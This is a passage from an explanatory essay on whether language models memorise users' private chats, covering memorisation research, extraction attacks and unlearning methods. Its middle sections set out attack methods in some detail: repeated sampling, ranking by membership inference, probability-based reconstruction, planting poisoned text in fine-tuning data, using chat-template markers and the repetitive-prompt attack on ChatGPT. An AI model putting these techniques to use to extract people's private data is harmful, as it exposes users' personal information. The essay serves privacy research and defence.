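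Rarity matters because training pushes hardest on tokens the model predicts poorly. A model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient pushes its score up in proportion to $1 - p$. At $p = 0.99$ the push is 0.01, and at $p = 0.1$, typical for a digit of an unfamiliar phone number, it is 0.9. A model can learn from other people's writing to expect "know" after "my sister doesn't", but it can't learn Mara's digits that way, so the loss on them falls only if the weights link those digits to the words around them.

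However, being unusual does not make up for a passage appearing only once. Most of the 604 memorised passages that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 were widely copied text such as news headlines, error logs and licences. Only 35 contained random strings and 32 contained contact details.

One result seems to contradict this. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) prompted GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, with the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages that occur exactly once in its training data. Their best method recovered the next 50 tokens word for word about half the time. But the passages come from a benchmark built for extraction contests, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary text. A passage that occurs only once word for word can also have near-copies elsewhere in the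 data.

### Early text fades

A model can lose what it memorised as it trains on other text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues found that exposure jumped after each batch that contained the canary, then tended to fall until the canary appeared again. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues studied the effect in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), and Wei and colleagues confirmed it in pre-training with the Hubble models. When they planted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than planting them throughout.

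The risk that a model memorises Mara's chat during fine-tuning depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Fine-tuning would seem the most dangerous stage because it comes after pre-training, but developers often shrink the learning rate towards the end. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, one of the company's open models, to classify questions from bank customers. They planted four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits, and showed the model each code eight times.

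| Where the eight appearances fell | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, shrinking learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 bits | 8.8 bits |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Last fifth | 13.3 bits | 1.3 bits |

The model completely memorised codes it saw late in training when the learning rate was constant, but the last codes left almost no trace when the rate shrank, because the weights were barely changing by then. So nobody can infer Mara's risk from the date of her chat without knowing the provider's training schedule.

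### Bringing faded memories back

Fading lowers the chance that a model will output something, but the information may still be in the weights. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether further fine-tuning could bring it back. They took 3,000 email addresses from the energy company Enron's archive and paired each with a name derived from it, such as Alice Smith for alice.smith@domain.com. They trained language models on the pairs, then on Wikipedia text, which made the models worse at recalling the addresses. They set aside 100 pairs as targets.

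The simulated attacker had only the final model and none of the real addresses. The attacker used the model to generate six addresses for each name, kept the 50 to which the model gave the highest probability, whether or not they were correct, and briefly fine-tuned a small set of added weights on them. Across six models with up to about 4 billion weights, this recovered between 6 and 21 more of the 100 targets. The number recovered rose from 42 to 63 for GPT-2 Medium and from 40 to about 53 for Qwen3-4B, a more recent model.

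The attack didn't need the targets' names either. With invented names in the fine-tuning data, GPT-2 Medium still recovered 57 of the 100 addresses. Li and colleagues also attached the same added weights to a matching model that had never trained on the 100 targets. That model got 13 addresses right both before and after the weights were added, presumably because some addresses are easy to guess from a name. The extra recoveries therefore depended on earlier training on the targets.

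Li and colleagues' experiment gives only limited support to their warning that routine customisation could reawaken private information. They fine-tuned the models on the same task they wanted to revive, which was producing an email address for a name. The gain in recall disappeared when they replaced the name-specific questions with a generic one. It also shrank sharply when they paired names with random strings, and almost vanished after they had applied an unlearning method to the targets. Mara's phone number is effectively a random string to a model, so this attack would probably do little to revive it. An email address built from her name would be at greater risk. The models also still recalled 21 to 55 of the 100 targets before the attack, so they had memorised the addresses far more strongly than they would be likely to after one mention.

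### Whose words the loss counts

Mireshghallah and Li worry about fine-tuning because it trains models repeatedly on small datasets. A chat that is one document among billions in pre-training might be one of 10,000 in fine-tuning, the number Schwarzschild and colleagues used. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on hospital records and financial texts for 10 to 25 epochs, so a model could train 25 times on a detail that appears only once in a patient's file.

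Whether that repetition does harm depends on which words count in the loss. If only the chatbot's replies count, Mara's message is only context. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a model doesn't memorise what users typed, but they didn't test that claim. Their attacks targeted the bots' own summaries of users' requests.

Szep and colleagues tested whether a model memorises personal details that appear only in its fine-tuning inputs, never in the text it has to produce. After fine-tuning, a small Llama model gave the patients' names in those inputs a higher probability than before. Given the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, it produced the right name 91 times, up from 25, but the number of different names it got right stayed at 15. A larger Llama model, with 8 billion weights, produced fewer correct names after fine-tuning than before.

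They also report that how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it, which they take as evidence that frequency matters less than people assume. Their count can't settle that, because they counted any name from the records as a match, whatever the prompt. The model produced about 9,600 matches before training on the records and 11,800 afterwards, so common names probably account for most of them.

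Suppose instead that the reply repeats Mara's number, as in "I'll ask a counsellor to ring you on...". Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the model mostly doesn't memorise the number, even when the reply counts in the loss, provided the number is also visible in the user's message. In the bank experiment, 64 repetitions of a visible code left a median exposure below 1.2 bits. When they blanked out the code in the customer's message but left it in the reply, 16 repetitions reached the maximum of 13.3 bits. When they then put a new code in the message, the models trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

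The $1 - p$ push explains the difference. Once a model has learned to copy, it gives each visible digit a probability close to 1, so the loss on the reply is tiny and the weights hardly change. When the code is blanked out, the model cannot copy it, and the loss falls only if the weights link the customer's name and question to the code. A privacy filter that removed the number from Mara's message but missed it in the reply would recreate the condition that produced the strongest memorisation.

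Zhang and colleagues extracted many of the bots' summaries, even though the summaries restated details that were already in the conversation. The two findings may be compatible, because many of the recovered details, such as a type of food or part of town, come from short lists and are easy to guess, and the turn-by-turn examples repeated them. Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest that a model that has not yet learned to copy might memorise even text that is in its context.

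Most replies to a confession rephrase it, perhaps as "it sounds as though telling your sister frightens you", so they overlap with it only partly. Schwarzschild and colleagues imitated this by scrambling the visible code with a fixed rule, so that the model had to work out the answer. After four appearances, one scrambled version produced a median exposure of 8.8 bits, between the plainly visible code (under 2) and the hidden one (14.3, the maximum in that experiment). They expect other transformations to produce intermediate exposure too, but call it "a bigger leap" to assume that abstract facts about a person behave like codes.

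### How likely is it that Mara's disclosure stays?

None of these experiments measured a provider's real training run, so any estimate is a judgement. If Mara's chat went into pre-training once, the chance that the finished model would complete her phone number from the words before it is probably below one in a thousand, and perhaps far below. Smart Compose retained no trace of a single canary among a billion sequences, and GPT-2 needed hundreds of exposures to reproduce a link. The chat's tiny share of the corpus and later training also make recall less likely. The main reason for doubt is that the largest pre-trained models in the controlled experiments had 8 billion weights, while the biggest commercial models are almost certainly much larger, and larger models memorise from fewer copies. The estimate would also be wrong if she had pasted the same message into several chats.

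The closest measurement for fine-tuning comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for a single epoch. They left a code out of the input and put it in the reply, so the model had to predict it from the surrounding context, much as it would have to predict Mara's digits if the loss covered her message. A code that appeared once reached a median exposure of 4.1 bits, or 7.0 when the data also contained other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times. In a list of 20,000 candidates, these exposures would move the true code from around 10,000th place to about 1,200th or 160th. A single appearance is therefore more likely than not to leave a measurable trace.

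Recitation is much less likely. If the same 7 bits applied to a ten-digit phone number, nearly 80 million wrong numbers would still rank above the right one. After one exposure, a reasonable guess is a chance of about one in a hundred or less. Ten or more exposures, from repeated epochs or turn-by-turn examples, could make recitation more likely than not. If the loss covers only the replies, the chance is probably below one in a hundred even after several epochs, as long as the reply doesn't mention her number or her message shows it in full. Each of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify in their user help pages which case applies.

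The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how likely a model is to memorise the relapse. The Hubble chats suggest that, after pre-training, a model seldom links a person to what their messages imply, but nobody has tested a confession made once in fine-tuning data. If a sympathetic reply restates the relapse in new words, the case may fall between copying and recall, where Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes left a substantial trace.

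## Can private text be extracted from a model trained on conversations?

Researchers have extracted personal details from many models in experiments, including models fine-tuned on emails and on invented medical chats. To extract Mara's details, an attacker would have to make the model produce her words, then recognise them among its other output. Recognising them can be harder, because language models also make up convincing phone numbers and confessions.

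### Sampling and ranking

The simplest attack requires no knowledge of the victim. The attacker has the model generate many texts and keeps those that look most like training data. Carlini and colleagues extracted their 604 passages from GPT-2 this way. That is a small number compared with the several billion examples GPT-2 had trained on, according to *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, an account of a later attack.

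Attackers pick out likely training data by membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training set. Training makes the texts in that set more probable, so the simplest ranking puts the most probable texts first. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. A memorised sentence has low perplexity, but so does a common one like "Thank you for your help". Better rankings therefore compare a text's probability in the target model with a baseline for how probable it would be if the model hadn't trained on it. The baseline can come from a smaller model or from a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more than unusual text.

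Zhang and colleagues tested a booking assistant, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that was fine-tuned on 8,438 conversations to write a structured summary of each customer's request. They sampled 10,000 outputs without giving the model any customer's details, and 14% of the distinct summaries matched all or part of a real one. Among the 100 with the lowest perplexity, 26% matched. When they instead ranked the summaries by comparing each one's probability after the model's usual cue for a summary with its probability as stand-alone text, 42% of the top 100 matched.

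Al Sahili and colleagues found much smaller gains. They used GPT-Neo to generate 20 continuations of each passage, then tried a range of methods for ranking them. Most did about as well as ranking by probability alone, a few did slightly better, and two did worse. Ranking can only choose among continuations the model has already produced. Changing how the model sampled them made more difference, moving the rate of exact recovery between 39% and 51%.

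An attacker who couldn't check a model's output against the training data would badly overestimate how much private text they had extracted. Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. They gave each model 5,000 prompts per run and compared the results with the training data. When prompted with sentences that lead up to contact details, GPT-Neo wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real Enron addresses. When prompted with only blank email headers, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, wrote 4,963 such strings, of which about 374 were real.

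Some of those 374 may still be guesses, because a model that has learned the pattern first.last@enron.com can produce a real address by combining common names. To see how repetition affected the results, Makhlouf and colleagues pooled all 315,000 outputs and grouped the real details by how often each occurred in the training data.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
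|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The 1.4% recovery rate for phone numbers that occurred once is well above the estimate of less than one in a thousand for Mara's number after pre-training. But the rate hardly changes between one occurrence and five, which looks more like guessing than memorisation. Phone numbers within a company often share their first digits, so a model that has learned the pattern will sometimes guess a real one. The researchers also counted a number as recovered wherever it appeared, even if the model didn't connect it with its owner, and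 a number with no name attached would tell an attacker nothing about Mara.

### How many attempts it takes

Most early tests of extraction used one output per prompt and greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with its most probable token. Chatbots normally choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers, and an attacker can ask it again. If one sample yields the text with probability $q$, it fails with probability $1-q$. All of $n$ independent samples fail with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

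$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose that $q = 0.001$. A tester who asks once has a 0.1% chance of seeing the text and will almost certainly call it safe. After 100 samples the chance is 9.5%, and it reaches 90% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}300.$$

*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) uses the existing term *(n, p)-extractable* for a text that $n$ attempts produce with probability $p$. The text in this example is (2300, 0.9)-extractable. Mara's sister is unlikely to ask the same question 2,300 times, but an outsider could do it with a short program.

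The attacker would still have to identify the correct phone number among the samples. At $q = 0.001$, it appears 2.3 times on average among 2,300 samples, and the chance that it appears at least twice is about two in three. Wrong ten-digit numbers would seldom repeat, apart from stock examples such as those containing 555, so a repeated number would be a good clue even if the attacker had no access to the model's probabilities.

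Weakly memorized text is much harder to extract. After a single appearance in fine-tuning data, Mara's number might still rank below nearly 80 million wrong ones. Each of those would be at least as probable as hers, so $q$ would be at most about one in 80 million. An attacker would need at least 180 million samples for a 90% chance of producing her number, and would then have no obvious way to pick it out.

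In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) define safety by the number of queries an attacker would need. A model's interface is *(l, b)-inextractable* if anyone limited to querying it would need at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain $l$ consecutive tokens of protected text. They estimate $b$ from the rank of each correct token. A token ranked $r$-th can't have a probability above $1/r$, because $r-1$ others are at least as probable. This limit holds however randomly the model samples, since changing the randomness doesn't alter the ranking. If the model writes a phone number one digit at a time and each of Mara's ten digits ranks third, one attempt succeeds with probability at most $(1/3)^{10}$. The attacker then needs at least 59,049 attempts on average, which makes $b$ about 15.8.

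They also prove that the signal used in membership inference is a poor guide to how many samples an attacker needs. If training raised the probability of Mara's number from one in 10 billion to one in 10 million, the thousandfold rise would be strong evidence that the number was in the data, but an attacker would still need about 23 million samples for a 90% chance of seeing it. Conversely, a model may readily produce a famous passage even if leaving one particular copy out of the training data would barely have changed the passage's probability. An auditor who finds only a weak membership signal therefore can't rule out extraction.

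### Using what the attacker already knows

Someone looking for Mara's details probably already knows something about her, which can sharply reduce the number of attempts they need. When Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J the first twelve words of real Enron emails, it produced 180 real phone numbers per run, compared with 76 when they gave it blank headers. The real words made little difference for email addresses, with 413 recovered compared with 374.

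Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran the experiments closest to Mara's situation in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They built multi-turn medical and legal conversations, inserted invented personal details, and fine-tuned models on them. They then tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Their simulated attacker always knew the person's name. In some tests the attacker also had a summary of the person's symptoms or legal dispute, a few keywords, or the whole conversation with the personal details blanked out.

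Even limited context substantially increased the attacker's success. Mara's sister has plenty, since she knows about the four years of sobriety and has probably noticed that something is wrong. The blanked-out version also reflects a real risk, since someone who obtained a provider's anonymised chats could try to fill in the blanks with the model.

The method also ranks candidate cities by comparing each one's probability after a prompt about the target with its probability after a prompt that asks for a city without naming anyone. This lowers the rank of large cities that are likely for everybody and raises the rank of cities the model associates with the target. The attacker needs to see token probabilities to make this comparison. The results also concern details with one correct value, so they don't show whether an attacker could recover an unknown story.

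Zhang and colleagues gave their booking assistant the first items of real summaries from its training data and asked for the rest. In the best case, more than 70% of the 100 top-ranked completions were correct, compared with 42% without those items. This assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, though the researchers suggest that debugging logs or a connected service could leak similar fragments.

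An attacker who can see a model's token probabilities can also recover text that the model has memorised imperfectly. Chen and Shokri took 7,000 passages from the Pile and gave the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model all but the last ten tokens of each. The most probable token was correct at all ten positions in 10.5% of the passages, and at eight or nine positions in nearly another 19%. Ordinary tests would count the second group as safe because the output isn't an exact match.

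Their attack corrects the few wrong tokens by consulting a much smaller model. If the target model gives a candidate token the probability $p_f$ and the small model gives it $p_h$, its score is

$$\frac{2\,p_f}{1.5\,p_h + 0.5}.$$

Suppose Mara's number begins 557, and the attacker knows the first two digits. For the next digit, the target model gives "5" a probability of 0.40 and "7" a probability of 0.35. The small model, which was trained on many invented numbers that begin 555, gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The score is 0.73 for "5" and 1.22 for "7", so the attack correctly chooses "7", while greedy decoding would choose "5".

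The method recovered some passages that greedy decoding had missed completely, with one or two tokens wrong. But it started from more than 100 tokens of genuine text, which nobody but Mara and the provider is likely to have. Pythia completed over 40% of the computer code perfectly, but it usually got four to six of the ten tokens wrong for comments from the forum Hacker News, probably the nearest thing in the test to a chat.

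### Planting text before training

When a provider trains a model on its users' chats, an attacker can be one of those users. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) inserted a few dozen harmless-looking sentences into a model's training data, which taught the model to reveal secrets it was later trained on, such as credit card numbers in users' data. The attacker needed only a vague idea of the structure of the users' data. The attack recovered about 10% of the targeted secrets, and sometimes as many as 50%. Guessing a card number would almost never work.

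Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, adapted the idea to training data that users contribute. Their attacker submitted ordinary questions with answers, then submitted requests for a question on some topic, with the same questions as the answers. These requests teach the model to respond to a topic by producing a training question, including questions that other people contributed. The attacker never saw those people's questions, the model's probabilities or the name of the underlying model.

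They planted 50 of these questions in a set of about 5,000 and sampled about 40,000 outputs from each fine-tuned model. The share of other people's questions that came out almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and from 1.90% to 5.85% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a different dataset. Of the existing tools they tried for filtering out suspicious training data, even the best missed most of the planted examples.

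All the questions were about mathematics and programming, where standard phrasing makes a near-match easier. A question could count as extracted even if up to a fifth of its characters differed, or a quarter on the second dataset, so a version of Mara's message with the wrong phone number could pass. In the main experiments, the models were trained to predict the users' questions as well as the answers, which many developers avoid. The planted text made up about 2% of the training data, and a single user would struggle to plant that much at a company with hundreds of millions of users. The attack looks more dangerous for a small service, such as a sobriety app that fine-tunes its own model on a few thousand conversations.

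### Extraction from fine-tuned models

In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on collections of emails, then used a separate model of their own to search for prompts that would extract personal details. With 20 prompts and 200,000 outputs, they extracted up to 6,079 email addresses, 2,954 phone numbers and 36,385 names. Furukawa and Oprea object that public email collections such as Enron's may already have been in a model's pre-training data, so experiments of this kind can't isolate what was revealed because of fine-tuning. They therefore invented the personal details in their own medical and legal chats.

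Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, ran a much larger test on OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. During fine-tuning, developers add markers that show where the user's and the model's turns begin. These markers are normally absent from earlier training, so the model associates them with its fine-tuning examples. When the researchers gave the version with 13 billion weights only the opening markers, it wrote both a user's question and a reply. They did this a million times and searched the 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

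The amount of memorisation Barbero and colleagues detected depended on how they measured the similarity between the model's outputs and its training data. String matching counts the characters that differ. With the usual threshold of 0.9 out of 1, it classed hardly any of a first batch of 100,000 outputs as memorised. They preferred an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one example, the output repeated a training question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. String matching scored the pair at 0.70 and the embedding model at 0.986. With an embedding threshold of 0.95, they conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

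Unrelated-looking texts can also score highly, so these scores need a baseline. The average output scored 0.892 against its closest training example, but the average was still 0.857 when the researchers gave the model only the marker that begins any document. Some near-matches may therefore reflect what the model learned about fine-tuning questions in general, rather than memory of one example. But the outputs preserved enough of the original to be useful. A smaller model fine-tuned on about 930,000 of them performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the real examples, although it was clearly worse at following instructions.

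The tenfold figure doesn't mean that ten times as many private facts can leak. Barbero and colleagues were interested in data valuable to a competitor, for whom a maths question with different numbers is nearly as valuable as the original. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless to someone looking for Mara, but the error would barely change the embedding score. Matching by meaning suits the story of her relapse better, since it would catch a paraphrase. But it would probably also give a high score to "Joanna has started drinking again and her sister doesn't know", which reveals nothing about Mara. A privacy test would have to check whether the output connected the relapse to the right person.

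They also found signs of memorisation when the loss doesn't cover the user's words. Reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to reproduce the question, yet a 7-billion-weight model trained this way on maths problems wrote out some of the training questions word for word. Many of the questions also became more probable after the training, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

The researchers don't know what caused the increase. They measured it only on questions from the training set, so the model may have become more likely to write any maths question of that type. The pre-training data may also have included public maths problems. If the increase is real memorisation, leaving Mara's message out of the loss would protect her less than Zhang and colleagues assume.

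The attack on OLMo 2 works only if the attacker controls the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers. Anyone who runs a model with freely downloadable weights has this control. With ChatGPT or Claude, the provider inserts the markers, so a user would have to imitate them, which Barbero and colleagues consider difficult but perhaps not impossible.

### Commercial chatbots

A chatbot is further trained to answer helpfully and refuse some requests, so it seldom continues a document the way a raw language model does. This further training hides memorised text but doesn't necessarily remove it. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr discovered that a type of repetitive request made ChatGPT abandon its usual style and output text from its training data. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, about $200 of queries yielded more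 than 10,000 different training examples. The chatbot produced training text about 150 times as often as in normal use.

The published version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo this later training and extract thousands of training examples. Providers have since improved their safeguards, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction remains a risk. However, books and widely copied web pages are relatively easy to extract because a model may have trained on many copies of them.

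Providers have also made some attacks harder by hiding token probabilities. Liu and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as giving developers no token probabilities, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini give them for the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Hiding the probabilities blocks Chen and Shokri's method and the reconstruction of named people's details, at least in their published forms. It doesn't prevent repeated sampling, which needs only the model's output text.

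*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that three deployed models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, had output access credentials for online services. The researchers saw only the text the models produced. They found each credential in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but didn't test whether any still worked. Credentials are long, nearly random strings, so they resemble Mara's phone number more than a news article does. But these had already leaked onto the public web, where other programmers may have copied them many times.

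### Why no private chat has surfaced

Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a private conversation came out of a leading commercial model's weights. The chatbot Lee Luda revealed real people's messages, but it took them from a stored bank of replies. The lack of known cases may mean that the risk is low, or that outsiders have no way to confirm a leak when they see one.

There is good evidence that a chat is unlikely to be extracted if the model trained on it only once. Hundreds of thousands of attempts on seven models extracted only 3 of the 1,806 Enron addresses that occurred once. Private chats also lack the many copies that made books and web pages extractable. Removing names and numbers before training lowers the risk further.

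It is also hard to confirm that a private message came from the training data. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT in 2023 identified training data in its output by finding the same text in about ten terabytes of public web pages. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reports that they also checked 494 outputs by hand. They confirmed 70 as exact copies using their own collection and 150 using Google searches. A private chat would be in neither place. If ChatGPT had produced Mara's message word for word, the researchers could not have used these checks to tell it apart from a confession the model had invented.

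The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence about Mara, but it is some evidence against frequent leaks. More than a billion people use AI systems, and many presumably ask about themselves or people they know. If chatbots regularly gave strangers' real phone numbers alongside true stories about them, somebody would probably have recognised one and complained, as users of Scatter Lab's dating app did. An occasional leak could still go unnoticed, especially if it were a story, because few people would know whether it was true. If a chatbot told Mara's sister that Mara had relapsed, her sister couldn't tell whether the claim came from the training data or was a guess.

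For chats used once in pre-training, low risk probably explains most of the lack of confirmed extractions. For chats used in fine-tuning, especially over several passes, it probably matters more that extractions are hard to confirm, because extraction succeeds fairly often in experiments where researchers have the training data. The gap between the two is hard to measure from outside, but a provider could do it directly. *Extracting books from production language models* cites the developers of Gemini and Llama 3 among those who have checked whether a model given 50 tokens of a training text produces the next 50. A provider could run the same test on a sample of its users' chats, with thousands of attempts per chat, but none appears to have published the result.

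## How do unlearning methods work?

Suppose a provider ran that test and found that its model could complete Mara's phone number. The provider could retrain the model without her chat, which is exact unlearning. Or it could keep the existing model and either edit its weights or change only what reaches the user.

### Retraining in pieces

For a model like Llama 3, retraining means processing about 15 trillion tokens again to remove the few hundred in Mara's chat.

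In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which lets a provider remove data by repeating only part of the training run. The provider splits the data at random into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each shard alone. The models vote on every answer. Mara's chat is in one shard, so it has influenced only one model. If she wants it removed, the provider retrains that model without it. With 20 shards, this repeats 5% of the training.

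The provider can save more work by feeding each shard to its model in slices and storing a copy of the weights before each new slice. To delete Mara's chat, it restarts training from the last copy made before it used the chat. For a single deletion, slicing saves at most another third of the work on average.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If $K$ requests fall on shards at random, a given shard escapes them all with probability $(1-1/S)^K$, so the expected share of shards that need retraining is

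$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K.$$

With 20 shards and 50 deletion requests spread at random, about 92% of the shards ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) would need retraining, so handling the requests together takes nearly as much computation as retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappeared once requests outnumbered shards by more than three to one. They expected companies to stay below that limit because only about one item in a million attracts a deletion request. But the limit depends on the number of requests, so a large dataset can exceed it even at that rate. A billion chats would bring a thousand requests, and the provider would need more than 333 shards to save any computation.

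Using more shards weakens each model because it learns from less data. With 20 shards of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The correct label was among its top five guesses about 19 percentage points less often.

These problems are worse for a large language model. A twentieth of Llama 3's training data is 750 billion tokens, which takes a lot of computation to process again, yet a model trained on only that much would not match one trained on everything. Twenty image classifiers vote once per photo, but 20 language models would have to combine their probabilities for every token, which takes roughly 20 times the computation of running one model. The provider also has to choose sharding before training begins. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes sharding as impractical for a model already in use.

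The idea is more promising if chats enter training only at the fine-tuning stage. The provider could then pre-train one model on public text and shard only the chats. In an image version of this set-up by Bourtoule and colleagues, using ten shards reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Instead of running all the fine-tuned models, the provider could also merge their weights into a single model, and merge again after retraining one of them. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) explores this, but notes that merging methods tend to lose accuracy as the number of models grows.

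Other researchers have reduced the computation needed for exact deletion in smaller systems. *IDSISA* (2026) sorts data into shards by influence, which cut the number of shards retrained for a typical request from eight or nine out of ten to four or five. At Meta, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, describe a predictor that stores running totals of small corrections, so an example can be removed by subtracting its contribution. The predictor came within 2 percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets, but it only chooses labels. A language model's weights aren't running totals of this kind, because each update depends on all the updates before it.

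### Training against the text

Approximate methods start from the finished model. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, reverses the training step, moving the weights so that a text becomes less probable. For each item in the forget set $F$, let $x$ be a prompt, such as the words leading up to Mara's number, and let $y$ be the text to remove. The provider minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

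where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set. This is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. It doesn't rewind the original training, because later updates built on weights that Mara's chat had already shifted.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because $\log p$ has no lower bound, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Ordinary training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, and gradient ascent lowers it by the same amount. The push is weak while the model is confident in the token (0.1 when $p = 0.9$) and approaches its full strength of 1 as $p$ approaches 0.

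Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on TOFU, a test set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they applied gradient ascent to remove two of the authors, the model came closest to a retrained one after six steps, then quickly got worse. Longer runs ended in gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop.

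Developers therefore usually add a second term, computed on a retain set $R$. *Gradient difference* trains the model normally on the retain set while training it against the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. *KL regularisation* instead penalises the model for drifting away from the original weights' predictions:

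$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first version trains the model to predict the correct text in the retain set. The second trains it to match the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the invented authors in *TOFU*, tried both and concluded that neither unlearned effectively.

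### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

A developer can also give the model something else to say. *Preference optimisation*, in the form Maini and colleagues tested, replaces each private answer with a refusal $\tilde{y}$, such as "I don't know", and trains on it in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

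The loss has a lower bound, so the model is less likely to collapse. But the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of the private answer. The model can learn to begin with "I don't know" and still rank Mara's digits first if forced to write a number.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which developers normally use to teach chatbots which of two replies people prefer, compares the refusal with the private answer:

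$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(\tilde{y}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable than it was under the original model and the private answer becomes less probable. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained towards refusals, whether by this method or the simpler one, tended to answer "I don't know" even to common-sense questions.

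### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), drops the refusal from DPO and keeps only the answer to avoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

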